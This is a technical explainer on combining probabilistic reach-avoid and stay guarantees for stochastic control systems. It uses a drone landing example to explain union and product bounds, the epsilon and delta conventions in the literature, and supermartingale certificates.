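# Joint reach-and-stay guarantees for control policies in stochastic systems: how the bounds are combined and what their epsilon and delta levels mean

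## The controller, the requirement and the two kinds of probability

A joint reach-and-stay guarantee is a lower bound on the probability that a controlled system, under random disturbances, reaches a target region without first entering an unsafe one and then stays in the target region for a stated time. These guarantees come from control theory and from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems mathematically. They matter for drones, robots and cars, especially now that many controllers are neural networks. Most reinforcement learning algorithms, which train such networks by trial and error, optimise expected performance and ignore safety constraints, as Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022) note in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*; a drone controller can therefore perform very well on average and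 still crash on one flight in twenty.

Reaching the target and staying there need somewhat different proofs, so researchers usually bound the probability of each separately and then combine the two bounds. The combined bound is easy to misread because it can involve two kinds of probability, and papers use epsilon and delta inconsistently to denote them.

### The closed loop

In discrete time the system moves in steps. Its state x(t) is the list of numbers that describes it at step t: for a drone, position, velocity and tilt. The policy π, or controller, maps the state to a control action. A random disturbance w(t), such as a gust, enters at every step, and the dynamics f turn all of this into the next state:

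x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t)), w(t))

This is called the closed loop because the policy's action changes the state that the policy reads next. Žikelić and colleagues use this model, as do Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*. Both draw each disturbance independently from one fixed distribution. Gusts of wind last longer than one step, so real wind speeds at successive steps are not independent, but a modeller can make the wind speed part of the state and let w(t) stand for the random change in it. Once the policy and a starting state are fixed, the model assigns probabilities to trajectories, the sequences of states that the system may go through.

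In continuous time, the same loop becomes a stochastic differential equation, dX = f dt + g dW, where f is the drift, W is a standard Brownian motion and g sets the strength of the noise. Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2025) use this form in *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* and warn against applying discrete-time results to continuous-time systems. In their simplest example, the discrete-time system decays at a rate of ln 2, about 0.69, while the continuous-time version decays at 0.5.

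### Reaching, avoiding and staying

The requirement specifies an initial set, a target set and an unsafe set. All three are regions of the state space, so a target set can limit speed as well as position.

The reach-avoid event occurs when the state x(t) lies in the target set at some step t no later than the horizon H, and no state up to that step lies in the unsafe set. Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026), in *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems*, allow H to be finite or infinite and take the lowest probability of this event over all starting states in the initial set. A lower bound on that probability therefore holds for every permitted starting state, although a given trajectory may still fail by chance.

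The horizon matters because, if it is infinite, a drone that flies around safely for a week before arriving counts as a success. Žikelić et al. and Badings et al. both bound the infinite-horizon probability, which is never smaller than the probability of arriving by a deadline, so their bounds alone would not establish that a system will arrive on time.

The stay event occurs when, after arrival, the trajectory remains in the target set for a stated time, or forever. Arrival has to mean more than entering the target set, because a drone that crosses the edge of its landing zone at speed enters the set but will soon leave it. Neustroev and colleagues illustrate their definition with a trajectory that enters the target, leaves, then returns and settles, and they look for the later entry. This report uses "arrival set" for the states in which the reach stage can end and from which the stay bound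 must hold. For a drone, these would be low-speed states well inside the landing zone.

A requirement to stay in the target set forever is often impossible to meet. If the system has at least a fixed chance q > 0 of leaving at the next step from anywhere in the set, the chance of staying for n steps is at most (1 − q)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows, however small q is. Unbounded noise, such as Gaussian noise, usually has this effect on a bounded target. Neustroev and colleagues define an endless stay, but they assume that the noise vanishes at the point where the system settles. One of their two benchmarks, a pendulum with noise of constant strength, does not fit that assumption. *Context-Triggered Robust MPC for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) obtains a permanent stay from conditions that keep the system in the target under every disturbance in the model. If neither approach applies,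 the requirement should state a finite stay time.

### A drone and a landing zone

Suppose, for example, that a drone must reach a landing zone within 60 seconds and then hover there for 600 seconds. Its policy acts ten times a second, so the reach stage has 600 steps and the stay stage has 6,000. The initial set contains every state from which an operator may hand over control. The unsafe set contains the nearby buildings and the ground. The target set contains the states in which the drone is inside a box of air above the pad and within a speed limit.

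The operator sets two failure allowances. The reach allowance is ε_R = 0.03, and both a collision and a late arrival count against it. The stay allowance is ε_S = 0.02, and any excursion from the box during the 600 seconds counts against it, even one that the drone corrects at once. To meet the stay allowance, the chance of leaving at each step, if it were the same at every step, could be no more than about one in 300,000. If the stay bound holds from the whole arrival set, the two allowances add to 0.05, so the probability of meeting both requirements is at least 0.95.

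Nobody knows the true distribution of gusts at the site. The verifier bases each stage's bound on a finite set of recorded gusts. So the operator also sets a confidence shortfall for each stage, δ_R = δ_S = 0.001.

### How often a flight fails, how often the verifier is wrong

The 0.03 means that if the policy stays fixed and the wind varies, at most three approaches in a hundred fail in the long run. The 0.001 limits the probability that the verifier's claim of this bound is wrong. The recorded gusts may happen to be milder than the site's usual ones, and a bound computed from them may then be false. Salamati, Lavaei and colleagues (2021), in *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates*, explain this second kind of probability as follows. If the verifier repeated the whole procedure many times, each time on fresh data, at most the stated share of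 the runs would give a wrong bound. *Chance-constrained Unit Commitment via the Scenario Approach* (2019), a paper on scheduling power plants, describes it as the risk of drawing the samples from a "bad" set.

One probability sits inside the other:

P_data [ P_w (the reach stage fails) ≤ 0.03 ] ≥ 0.999

The inner probability is over disturbances in future flights, and the outer one is over the data the verifier collects. Once the data are collected, the inner statement is either true or false. The line does not mean "the drone is safe with probability 0.999".

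Suppose an operator flies a thousand drones at similar sites, using the same policy and the same analysis. The allowance of 0.03 permits about thirty failed approaches across the fleet. The shortfall of 0.001 applies to the fleet as a whole, not to one drone in the thousand, because every drone's guarantee depends on the same data. If the bound is false, it is false for every drone, and the analysis does not limit how far the true failure rate exceeds 3%. δ accounts only for bad luck in sampling from the right distribution, so it does not cover errors such as recording gusts only on calm afternoons.

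The meaning of a guarantee also depends on whether "for every starting state" comes before or after "with confidence at least 1 − δ". *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) guarantees that, with confidence at least 1 − δ over the sampled disturbances, a system that passes the paper's procedure stays safe over a finite horizon with probability at least 1 − ε. The formal statement applies to each starting state separately, which is weaker than confidence that the bound holds for all starting states together. The difference matters for a drone because its state on arrival is itself random.

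Some guarantees have no confidence term. Žikelić, Badings, Neustroev and Mazouz, with their colleagues, all assume that the dynamics and the noise distribution are known. Their bounds are theorems about a model and don't quantify the remaining doubt about whether that model fits the real system.

A stated failure probability can also apply either to each step or to a whole run, and it helps to check which. *Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances* (Gracia, Ho and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes safety probability from confidence, but its safety threshold applies at each time step, while its confidence covers the entire trajectory. A requirement of 0.97 per step is very weak over a long flight. If steps failed independently, a drone that just met it would survive 600 steps in about one of every 86 million flights. Real steps are far from independent, so the true figure would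 be better, but the per-step requirement does not determine by how much. *Trajectory Optimization of Stochastic Systems under Chance Constraints via Set Erosion* (2025) applies its constraint to the whole trajectory, and ε_R and ε_S apply in the same sense to the drone's two stages.

### Whose epsilon, whose delta

Some authors use the word "confidence" for the probability over disturbances. *Robustifying Model Predictive Control of Uncertain Linear Systems with Chance Constraints* (2024) uses "confidence level" for the probability with which the state must respect its limits. In *Solving Stochastic Constraints by Oracle-based Gradient Descent and Interval Arithmetic*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) plan paths around obstacles under random wind and propulsion. They call the chance that a path meets all its constraints "planning confidence", and certify values between 0.966 and 0.99999 on twelve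 test problems. The noise distributions in these problems are known, so the values are success probabilities and don't account for the chance of misleading data.

The meanings of ε and δ vary even more. Neustroev and colleagues use ε for the required probability of the reach-avoid event and δ for that of the stay event, and set both to 0.9 in their experiments. In work on PAC guarantees ("probably approximately correct", a term from learning theory), ε is the tolerated probability of failure and δ is the probability that the data are misleading. A reader used to the PAC convention would think that the policy may fail with probability 0.9, and that this guarantee may itself be wrong with probability 0.9.

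*On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025) also uses ε for required success. In much of the data-driven literature on barrier certificates, which are functions that bound the chance of entering an unsafe set, β is the chance that the data are misleading. β commonly has the same meaning in the scenario approach, which replaces a condition on all disturbances with the same condition on a finite sample of them. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) takes that approach but uses δ for the uncertain quantity itself. Badings and colleagues use ρ for required success, while Salamati and colleagues use it for tolerated failure.

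| Work | Probability over disturbances | Probability over data | Other uses of ε or δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neustroev and colleagues | ε, δ: required success in reaching and in staying | – | – |
| Mazouz and colleagues | δ: required reach-avoid success | – | – |
| Žikelić and colleagues | p: required reach-avoid success | – | ε: expected fall of the certificate per step |
| *Trajectory Optimization of Stochastic Systems under Chance Constraints via Set Erosion* | δ: tolerated failure | – | – |
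| Wu and colleagues | ε: tolerated failure | δ | – |
| Salamati and colleagues | ρ: tolerated failure | β | δ: margin in a sampled inequality |
| *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* | ε: tolerated violation | β | δ: the uncertain quantity |
| Gracia and colleagues | p_safe: required success at each step | β | ε: size of a set of candidate distributions |

From here on, ε_R and ε_S denote the allowed probabilities of failure over the disturbances, and δ_R and δ_S denote one minus the confidence levels over the data. The experiments of Neustroev and colleagues use ε_R = ε_S = 0.1 and have no δ.

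### Between test flights and worst-case proof

Test flights alone are not enough to show that the drone's policy meets the requirement. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) treats rigorous testing before deployment as a requirement for safety-critical autonomy, but the Stanford thesis *Approximate methods for validating autonomous systems in simulation* argues that failures of such systems are too rare for physical testing to be relied on. A policy that fails three approaches in a hundred, the most the requirement allows, will still complete fifty in a row with probability 0.22. Each flight also begins from a single state, whereas the requirement covers the whole initial set.

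In a worst-case proof, the engineer fixes a range of disturbances and shows that the requirement holds for every sequence within it, without using probabilities. The range can be hard to choose. Gaussian noise has no upper limit, and *Robust Cislunar Low-Thrust Trajectory Optimization under Uncertainties via Sequential Covariance Steering* (2025), on spacecraft trajectories, uses probabilistic constraints for that reason. If the engineer limits the range to the strongest gust on record, the proof has to cover that gust blowing in the worst direction at all 6,000 steps of the hover. Gracia and colleagues find plans made this way overly conservative because they ignore how unlikely the extremes are. Wu and colleagues add that the search for a worst-case proof can fail.

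*Context-Triggered Robust MPC for Temporal Logic Specifications* proves reaching, avoiding and staying with probability one. Its argument for staying covers the worst case. Its argument for reaching needs only some minimum chance of progress at each step, which makes arrival certain in the long run but would not show whether the drone arrives within 60 seconds.

A certificate is a function of the state whose checked inequalities prove a bound on a probability. It works like a danger score that is low across the initial set, high across the unsafe set and, until the drone reaches the target, falls on average at each step (a process of this kind is a supermartingale). Such a score is unlikely to climb from the low level to the high one, and the ratio of the levels limits the probability that it does. The average weights extreme gusts by their probability, so they count without dominating the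 analysis. The inequalities concern one step at a time from every relevant state, so a single check can cover long flights from a whole region of starting states.

The function can come from any source, even a neural network trained on guesses, as long as the inequalities hold. Failing to find a certificate does not show that the policy is unsafe, because a different function, or a finer check of the same one, might still succeed.

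## Combining a reach bound and a stay bound

Suppose a verifier has shown that the drone completes its approach with probability at least p and its hover with probability at least q. The operator wants a single lower bound on the probability that the whole flight succeeds. Subtracting both permitted failure probabilities, 1 − p and 1 − q, from 1 always gives a valid bound, p + q − 1. The product pq is slightly higher, but it is a valid bound only if the stay bound holds from every state in which the approach can end.

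### Adding the permitted failures

Let R be the reach-avoid event and S the stay event. The flight fails if either of them fails to occur. The probability that at least one of several failures occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, because the sum counts any overlap more than once. This is the union bound, also called Boole's inequality:

P(R fails or S fails) ≤ (1 − p) + (1 − q)

Subtracting both sides from one gives the joint bound. With p = 1 − ε_R and q = 1 − ε_S, it is

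P(R and S) ≥ p + q − 1 = 1 − ε_R − ε_S

For the drone, 0.97 + 0.98 − 1 = 0.95.

The two failures don't have to be independent. A gusty day may make a drone late and then blow it out of the box. In 1,000 flights with 30 failed approaches and 20 failed hovers, 970 succeed if all 20 hover failures happen on flights that were already late, and 950 succeed if no flight fails in both ways. Both cases fit the same p and q, so p and q alone cannot guarantee a success probability above 0.95.

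In a reach-and-stay task, the two failures often cannot both occur on the same flight, since a drone that hits a building never gets to hover. The verifier has to decide whether such a flight also counts as a stay failure. If it does, the stay figure already includes every reach failure, and adding the two allowances counts those flights twice. If the verifier counts stay failures only on flights that arrived in time, each failed flight is counted once, and the total failure probability is exactly the sum of the reach and stay failure probabilities.

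When p + q is 1 or less, the joint bound is zero or negative and therefore useless. Suppose the wind blows from the north on half of all days and from the south on the rest. A drone reaches the pad only in a north wind, which then always pushes it out again. Half of all flights fail to arrive and the other half arrive but fail to stay, so each stage has a success level of 0.5 and no flight succeeds.

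### Multiplying the success levels

The product rule depends on the Markov property, which means that, given the present state, the past does not affect the probabilities of future states. The closed loop has this property if the policy reads only the state and each disturbance is independent of the earlier ones. If the policy also keeps a running average of past measurements, the state has to include that average.

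The drone arrives at a different time τ on each flight, so the argument needs the strong Markov property, which extends the same idea to stopping times, the random times that an observer can recognise as they happen. The first entry into the arrival set is a stopping time, but the last entry into the landing zone is not, because the observer would have to know that the drone will never leave again.

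Let s(x) be the probability that the drone stays for the full 600 seconds when it begins its hover in state x. Suppose the verifier has shown that s(x) ≥ 1 − ε_S for every x in the arrival set. Write 1_R for a variable that equals one if the approach succeeds and zero otherwise, and E for the average over disturbances. Then

P(R and S) = E[1_R · s(x(τ))] ≥ (1 − ε_S) · P(R) ≥ (1 − ε_R)(1 − ε_S)

This bound has the same form as the rule for independent events, but it holds even when R and S are strongly correlated, because it uses the worst state in the arrival set. Drones, for example, can show such a correlation, since those that arrive gently probably hover better.

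The product (1 − ε_R)(1 − ε_S) expands to 1 − ε_R − ε_S + ε_R ε_S, so it improves on the sum bound by only ε_R ε_S. Two success levels of 0.9 give 0.81 instead of 0.80. The drone's levels give 0.9506 instead of 0.95, or six more successful flights in ten thousand. The difference arises because the sum applies the 2% allowance for hovering to all flights, while the product applies it only to flights that arrive. In a thousand flights, 970 arrive, so the allowance is 19.4 flights instead of 20.

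Neustroev and colleagues give no joint figure for their two levels of 0.9. They define the stay level as a probability over all runs, but their proof supports reading it as a probability given arrival. In the proof, the reach stage ends when the certificate falls to a low value α_S, well inside the target. The system can't leave the target unless the certificate exceeds a higher value β_S, and the probability that it later climbs back to β_S is at most α_S/β_S. This bound applies only to runs that have arrived, because the certificate is still high on a run that strayed towards the unsafe set. The two levels should therefore be multiplied. If the ratio is a valid stay bound from every state in the inner set, the joint probability is at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

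The inner set can be small, because a stay level of 0.9 requires α_S to be at most a tenth of β_S. Neustroev and colleagues train their certificates with a ratio of one to forty to leave some slack for the verifier.

### Gaps between the two proofs

Two correct bounds can fail to combine, most often because the reach proof ends in a larger set than the one where the stay proof begins. Suppose the reach bound covers entry into the landing zone at any permitted speed, while the stay bound holds only for slow drones near the centre. Neither proof covers a drone that has just crossed the edge. The engineer can prove the reach bound again with the smaller set as its target, which usually lowers the bound, or add a settling stage from the edge of the zone to the smaller set, with its own bound on the probability of failure. If settling fails with probability at most 0.01, the drone's joint bound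 falls from 0.95 to 0.94.

A stay bound that averages over starting states can be too low if the system arrives in some states more often than the average assumes. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) proves such averaged guarantees for deterministic dynamics, where the only randomness is the draw of the starting state from a fixed distribution. Suppose a verifier draws hover states uniformly from the arrival set and finds that 2% of hovers fail. If the wind brings every real drone into the same tenth of that set, and the failures are all there, as many as 20% of real hovers may fail. The product rule avoids this problem by requiring the stay bound to hold from each arrival state. An averaged bound can be used in the sum only if the average is over the states in which drones really arrive.

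If the reach bound has no deadline, the joint bound has none either. The stay bound runs from the moment of arrival, so it can end before the required period does. If a drone had to occupy the zone from second 60 to second 660 but arrived at second 20, a 600-second stay bound would end at second 620, forty seconds too early. To cover every possible arrival time, the verifier would have to prove a stay of up to 660 seconds.

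Both proofs must also describe the same physical system. In *Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Badings, Romao and colleagues (2022) consider a drone whose mass lies somewhere between 0.75 and 1.25 kg. They have no basis for treating some masses as more likely than others, so they require their bound to hold for every mass in the range. In simulation, their controller met its computed bound from every starting state, while a controller designed for exactly 1 kg fell short of its bound from 6% of starting states when the true mass was at the limit of the range. If a reach proof covers this whole range but a stay proof covers only 0.9 to 1.1 kg, the joint bound holds only for the narrower range. But if the two proofs assume different exact noise distributions, no wind satisfies both assumptions, and the sum has no meaning.

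The policy may change at arrival, from an approach controller to a hover controller, but each bound must apply to the policy used in that stage. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues construct an example in which a policy change that looks small makes a safe system unsafe. The system starts in a safe set and always stays there under a simple policy. The engineer records a simplified model's errors on these runs and uses them to set the safety margin of a new controller. But the model has the direction of the control's effect wrong, so the new controller pushes the system towards the boundary of the safe set instead of away from it. For some settings, every run under the new controller becomes unsafe. An engineer who retrains the drone's hover policy after verification would likewise need a new stay bound.

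### Adding the confidence levels

When the bounds rest on samples, the reach statement is false with probability at most δ_R and the stay statement with probability at most δ_S. By the union bound over the data, both statements are true with probability at least 1 − δ_R − δ_S. Whenever both are true, the union bound over disturbances limits the probability that the flight fails. Together these give

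P_data [ P_w (R and S) ≥ 1 − ε_R − ε_S ] ≥ 1 − δ_R − δ_S

For the drone, the joint success probability is at least 0.95, with confidence at least 0.998. The verifier can use the same recorded gusts for both stages, since the union bound doesn't require the two possible errors to be independent. If the product rule applies, the lower bound on the joint success probability rises from 0.95 to 0.9506 at the same confidence.

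The stay statement has to be true for all arrival states together. A guarantee like that of Wu and colleagues, whose confidence level covers one starting state at a time, may be true for most arrival states and false for a few on the same data. The verifier can still derive a joint figure if the engineer fixed the policy before collecting the data. On average over possible data sets, the share of flights that arrive in a state with a false bound is at most δ_S. Markov's inequality limits how often a non-negative quantity can greatly exceed its average, and it implies that this share is above η with probability at most δ_S/η. If the verifier writes off those flights as failures, the result is

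P_data [ P_w (R and S) ≥ 1 − ε_R − ε_S − η ] ≥ 1 − δ_R − δ_S/η

With η = 0.01, the drone's joint bound drops only from 0.95 to 0.94, but the confidence drops from 0.998 to 0.899. Restoring the original confidence would require a much smaller δ_S for each state.

### Three meanings of 1 − ε − δ

An expression of the form "one minus two small numbers" can be any of three different statements, depending on what the two numbers are.

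| What is subtracted from 1 | What the result bounds | The drone's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Two failure allowances, ε_R and ε_S | The probability, over disturbances, that both stages succeed | 0.95 |
| Two confidence shortfalls, δ_R and δ_S | The probability, over data, that both certified statements are true | 0.998 |
| One allowance and one shortfall, ε_R and δ_R | The probability, over data and one new flight together, that the approach succeeds | 0.969 |

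The notation can obscure whether ε and δ are probabilities of success or failure. Neustroev and colleagues use them as success probabilities, so when ε + δ = 1.8, the union bound gives a joint success probability of at least ε + δ − 1 = 0.8. The formula for failure probabilities, 1 − ε − δ, would give −0.8.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues add two confidence shortfalls, δ and δ_β. Their safety margin depends on a constant that limits how much the model's error can grow when the policy changes. An engineer can derive this constant mathematically or estimate it from data with confidence 1 − δ_β. Estimating it lowers the confidence in the whole guarantee from 1 − δ to 1 − δ − δ_β. The permitted failure probability on a new run, α, stays the same.

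The merged version in the last row of the table treats collecting the data and flying once as a single experiment. With probability at least 1 − δ_R the data are good, and the approach then succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε_R. Even if every approach fails after bad data, the overall success probability is at least (1 − δ_R)(1 − ε_R), which is no less than 1 − ε_R − δ_R. The merged version is most useful when the data also affect the flight, for example if the engineer used them to set the policy's safety margin.

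Merging the pair of levels into one probability loses information. The drone's merged failure probability of 0.031 is an average over all the data sets the verifier might have collected. It could come from a policy that fails 3.1% of the time whatever the data, or from one that is nearly perfect after most data sets and always fails after a few. By Markov's inequality, an operator who knows only the average can conclude with 90% confidence that the failure probability is below 0.31, ten times the average. The original pair is far more informative because it bounds the failure probability by 0.03 with 99.9% confidence.

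Conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past errors to bound the next one, comes in both forms. The engineer ranks the errors from n earlier runs and picks one near the top as the threshold. In the merged form, a new run stays within the threshold with probability at least 1 − α, taken over the n earlier runs and the new one together. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use the nested form for their main results. It guarantees, with confidence at least 1 − δ over the n earlier runs, that a new run stays within the threshold with probability at least 1 − α. By their formulas, with 1,000 runs, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, the threshold is the 901st smallest error in the merged form and the 959th in the nested form, so the controller has to allow for a larger error in the nested form.

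### Chains of tasks

A delivery drone may have to pass several waypoints before it lands. By the union bound, the chance that all the tasks succeed is at least one minus the sum of their failure allowances, however many tasks there are. The product rule also works for any number of tasks, provided that the bound for each task holds from every state in which the previous task can end.

*Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) presents a learning algorithm based on this product. The algorithm turns a description of reach-avoid tasks, some in sequence and some as alternatives, into a graph. Each vertex is a region of states, and each edge is the task of getting from one region to the next without entering an unsafe set. For each edge, the algorithm trains a neural network policy together with a certificate, and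 searches for the highest success probability it can prove.

The algorithm scores each region in the graph after all the regions that lead to it. To score a region, it multiplies the score of each region directly before it by the bound for the connecting edge and keeps the largest result. It ignores any region whose score is below the required probability, because further multiplication cannot raise the score. The controller follows the best route and switches to the next policy when the system enters the next region. Since the proof for each edge covers its entire starting region, the arrival-set condition holds at every switch.

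Žikelić and colleagues tested the method on a simulated agent that has to cross a building of nine rooms under random disturbances without touching the walls. Their earlier method, applied to the whole journey at once, could not prove any bound. The graph method found a route with three edges, for which it proved success probabilities of 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5%. Multiplying these probabilities gives, apart from rounding, the reported bound of 33.0% for the whole journey.

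The choice of rule matters a great deal here because the three failure allowances are large, at 27.7%, 38.5% and 25.5%. Subtracting their sum from 1 gives a joint bound of 8.3%, while multiplying the three success probabilities gives 33%. Even 33% is far too low for a real vehicle, but the experiment shows that a chain of short proofs can succeed where a single long one fails. The guarantee weakens quickly as legs are added. To achieve 0.95 over ten legs, a drone needs a failure allowance of about 0.005 per leg under either rule.

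All the tasks in this system are reach-avoid tasks. Adding a final hover would require a separate stay bound that holds from every state in the last region, and that bound would be one more factor in the product.

### All the transitions of an abstraction

Žikelić and colleagues can compare all the routes and keep the best one without weakening the guarantee, because they know the noise distribution and have proved every bound. If a verifier instead computes twenty bounds from samples, each with confidence 0.95, there is a good chance that at least one is too high, and a search for the highest bound tends to select that one. The confidence level has to cover all the candidates, including those the search rejects.

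In *Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Badings and colleagues divide the state space into L regions and define M actions, each of which steers the system towards a chosen set. The result is a finite abstraction, a simplified model that records only which region the system is in. The noise distribution is unknown, so the probability of moving to a given region under a given action is also unknown. The method computes lower and upper limits on each of these probabilities from samples of the noise.

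Each limit is wrong with probability at most β, so the union bound gives a shortfall of at most 2β for each interval. There are at most LM different intervals, because an action has the same possible outcomes wherever the controller uses it. A second use of the union bound shows that all of them are correct with confidence at least

1 − 2βLM

The software then searches for the policy with the best worst-case performance over all the probabilities that the intervals allow. If the intervals are correct, the resulting bound is valid for every policy, so the search can include any number of policies.

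In their drone benchmark, Badings and colleagues use a 24-by-20 grid, which has 480 regions. With one action per region, the abstraction would have up to 230,400 intervals, and a total shortfall of 0.001 would require β to be about 2 × 10⁻⁹. Making β this small adds relatively few samples, because the required number grows only with the logarithm of 1/β. The number of distinct intervals is often below LM, and the verifier may use this smaller number because it depends on the regions and actions, not on the sampled noise.

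The formula does not depend on the number of time steps. If the intervals are correct, they are correct at every step, so a longer flight does not reduce the confidence. Badings, Romao and colleagues (2023) use this in *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions* to cover reach-avoid tasks with no deadline. An earlier version of that work guaranteed only individual transitions. The 2023 paper extends the guarantee to the whole abstraction, which can have hundreds of millions of transitions.

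A verifier could also compute both the reach bound and the stay bound from one such abstraction. Both bounds would be true whenever all the intervals were correct, so a single shortfall would cover both stages, instead of the sum of δ_R and δ_S.

### Updating the policy and replanning in flight

An engineer may keep collecting data after deployment and update the policy many times. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues guarantee the safety of each update separately, with confidence 1 − δ. The guaranteed confidence that all the updates are safe is lower, because the δ values add up. With δ = 0.001 for every update, it falls to zero after a thousand updates.

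The engineer can avoid this by giving update j its own shortfall δ_j and making the shortfalls shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite. For example, if the first shortfall is 0.0005 and each later one is half the one before, the total is at most 0.001 for any number of updates. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use such a series to analyze how the safety margin settles over time. They show that a bound on the margin's error holds at every update in a sequence with confidence at least one minus the sum of the δ_j. For an endless sequence, they require the sum to be below one.

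If the shortfall halves at each update, the twentieth update would already need a shortfall of about one in a billion. Shortfalls proportional to 1/j² also have a finite sum, and with the same total of 0.001, the twentieth would be about 1.5 in a million. Later updates would therefore need less data than with halving.

Each flight uses only one version of the policy, so the failure allowances do not add up over these updates. If the guarantee for that version holds, the flight fails with probability at most α. But if replanning happens during a flight, that flight depends on several plans, and a failure of any of them can end it.

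*Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (Naveed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studies vehicles that replan while they learn about unknown quantities such as tyre friction. In the probabilistic version of the method, a plan made at time t_k must be safe with probability at least 1 − ε_k. Adding the ε_k does not give a bound for the whole journey, because they refer to different distributions. At each replanning, the distribution is uniform over the friction values that are still possible, and this range shrinks as the vehicle learns. If the distribution stayed the same, the probability that at least one plan fails would be at most the sum of the ε_k. The model also treats the true friction as a fixed number, so the uniform distribution is an assumption made for the safety check and does not describe how often each value occurs.

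### When confidence levels can be multiplied

The Šidák correction, named after the Czech statistician Zbyněk Šidák, replaces the sum of the shortfalls with a product of the confidence levels. If m statements are independent and each has a shortfall of δ, all of them are true with probability at least (1 − δ)^m. To achieve a total shortfall of δ_total, the verifier can therefore allow each statement

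δ = 1 − (1 − δ_total)^(1/m)

which is slightly more than the δ_total/m that the union bound permits.

The simplest way to make the statements independent is to use independently collected data for each. Full independence is not essential, so the verifier may use the reach data to choose the arrival set and then collect new gusts for the stay bound. If the stay statement has confidence 1 − δ_S whatever the reach data were, both statements are true with probability at least (1 − δ_R)(1 − δ_S), by the same argument as the product rule for the two stages. The updates of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues also meet this condition, because each one uses new runs.

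The correction generally doesn't apply when several statements use the same data, except for particular kinds of statistics. In the abstractions of Badings and colleagues, many intervals share the same noise samples, so the union bound is the right choice. It is also the right choice for the drone if the verifier uses one set of recorded gusts for both stages. Collecting a second set just to apply the correction would raise the confidence from 0.998 to 0.998001.

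## Bounding the probability of reaching the target safely

The rules for combining two bounds apply only once both bounds are known. A verifier that knows the dynamics and the noise distribution usually bounds the reach stage by finding a certificate and then applying a short theorem about random processes that tend to decrease.

### Supermartingales and Ville's inequality

Formally, a supermartingale is a random process whose expected next value, given the past, is never above its present value:

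E[X(t+1) | X(0), …, X(t)] ≤ X(t)

A gambler's fortune in a casino is the standard example. The gambler may win for a while, but no bet has a positive expected gain. If the gambler cannot borrow, the fortune never falls below zero, and this limits how likely it is to grow large. Someone who walks in with €100 has at most a one-in-ten chance of ever holding €1,000, whatever the betting strategy. In general, for a non-negative supermartingale and any level λ > 0,

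P(X(t) ≥ λ at some time t) ≤ E[X(0)] / λ

This is Ville's inequality, also called the maximal inequality. To prove it, suppose that the gambler stops playing on first reaching λ. Stopping early cannot make an unfavourable game favourable, so the expected fortune after n rounds is still at most E[X(0)]. A gambler who has reached λ by then holds at least λ, and any other gambler holds at least zero, so the expected fortune is at least λ times the probability of having reached λ by round n. That product is therefore at most E[X(0)], and dividing by λ and letting n grow gives the inequality.

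The right-hand side does not depend on the number of rounds, so the bound covers a flight of any length. A sum of per-step failure probabilities, by contrast, grows with the length of the flight.

### The reach-avoid supermartingale

Žikelić and colleagues apply the inequality to a function V of the system's state, which they call a reach-avoid supermartingale. For a required success probability p below 1, it must meet four conditions:

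1. V(x) ≥ 0 in every state.
2. V(x) ≤ 1 in every initial state.
3. V(x) ≥ 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state.
4. There is a fixed amount c > 0 such that, in every state outside the target where V(x) ≤ 1/(1 − p), the expected value of V after one step is at most V(x) − c.

For the drone, p = 0.97, so V must be at least 33.3 wherever the drone would hit a building or the ground.

To see why these conditions give a success probability of at least p, we follow V along a trajectory and stop when the system enters the target or V reaches 1/(1 − p), whichever happens first. Until then, condition 4 makes V fall on average, so the stopped process is a non-negative supermartingale. It starts at 1 or below, so by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches 1/(1 − p) is at most 1 − p. By condition 3, the system cannot enter the unsafe set unless V reaches that level, so the probability of entering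 the unsafe set before the target is also at most 1 − p.

Every step before stopping lowers the expected value of V by at least c. Since V starts at no more than 1 and cannot go below zero, the expected number of steps before stopping is at most 1/c, so the trajectory stops with probability one. This rules out cases such as a drone that circles forever without crashing or arriving. The probability that the trajectory stops because V is too high is at most 1 − p. Otherwise, it stops in the target without having entered the unsafe set. If c were zero, the conditions would still limit the probability of a crash, but they would not show that the system ever reaches the target.

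Condition 4 also requires V to be defined wherever the next step might land. Žikelić and colleagues assume that the system cannot leave a bounded state space. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification*, object that many systems can leave any bounded region. Gaussian gusts, for example, can carry a drone out of a region of any size. They therefore require V to be at least 1/(1 − p) everywhere outside the chosen region, so that leaving it counts as a failure.

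### An example small enough to check by hand

Consider a system with one state variable,

x(t+1) = 0.8x(t) + w(t)

where w is uniform between −0.1 and 0.1. The system starts with |x| ≤ 1, the target is |x| ≤ 0.2 and the unsafe set is |x| ≥ 3.

One candidate for V is x². The average of w is zero and the average of w² is 1/300, so the expected value of V after one step is 0.64x² + 1/300. V therefore falls by 0.36x² − 1/300 on average, which is at least 0.011 everywhere outside the target. V is at most 1 at the start and at least 9 in the unsafe set. Setting 1/(1 − p) = 9 gives p = 8/9, or about 0.889.

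With V = x⁴, the expected next value is 0.4096x⁴ + 0.0128x² + 0.00002. At the edge of the target this is 0.00119, below the present value of 0.0016, and the decrease is larger farther out. The unsafe level is now 81, so p = 80/81, or about 0.988.

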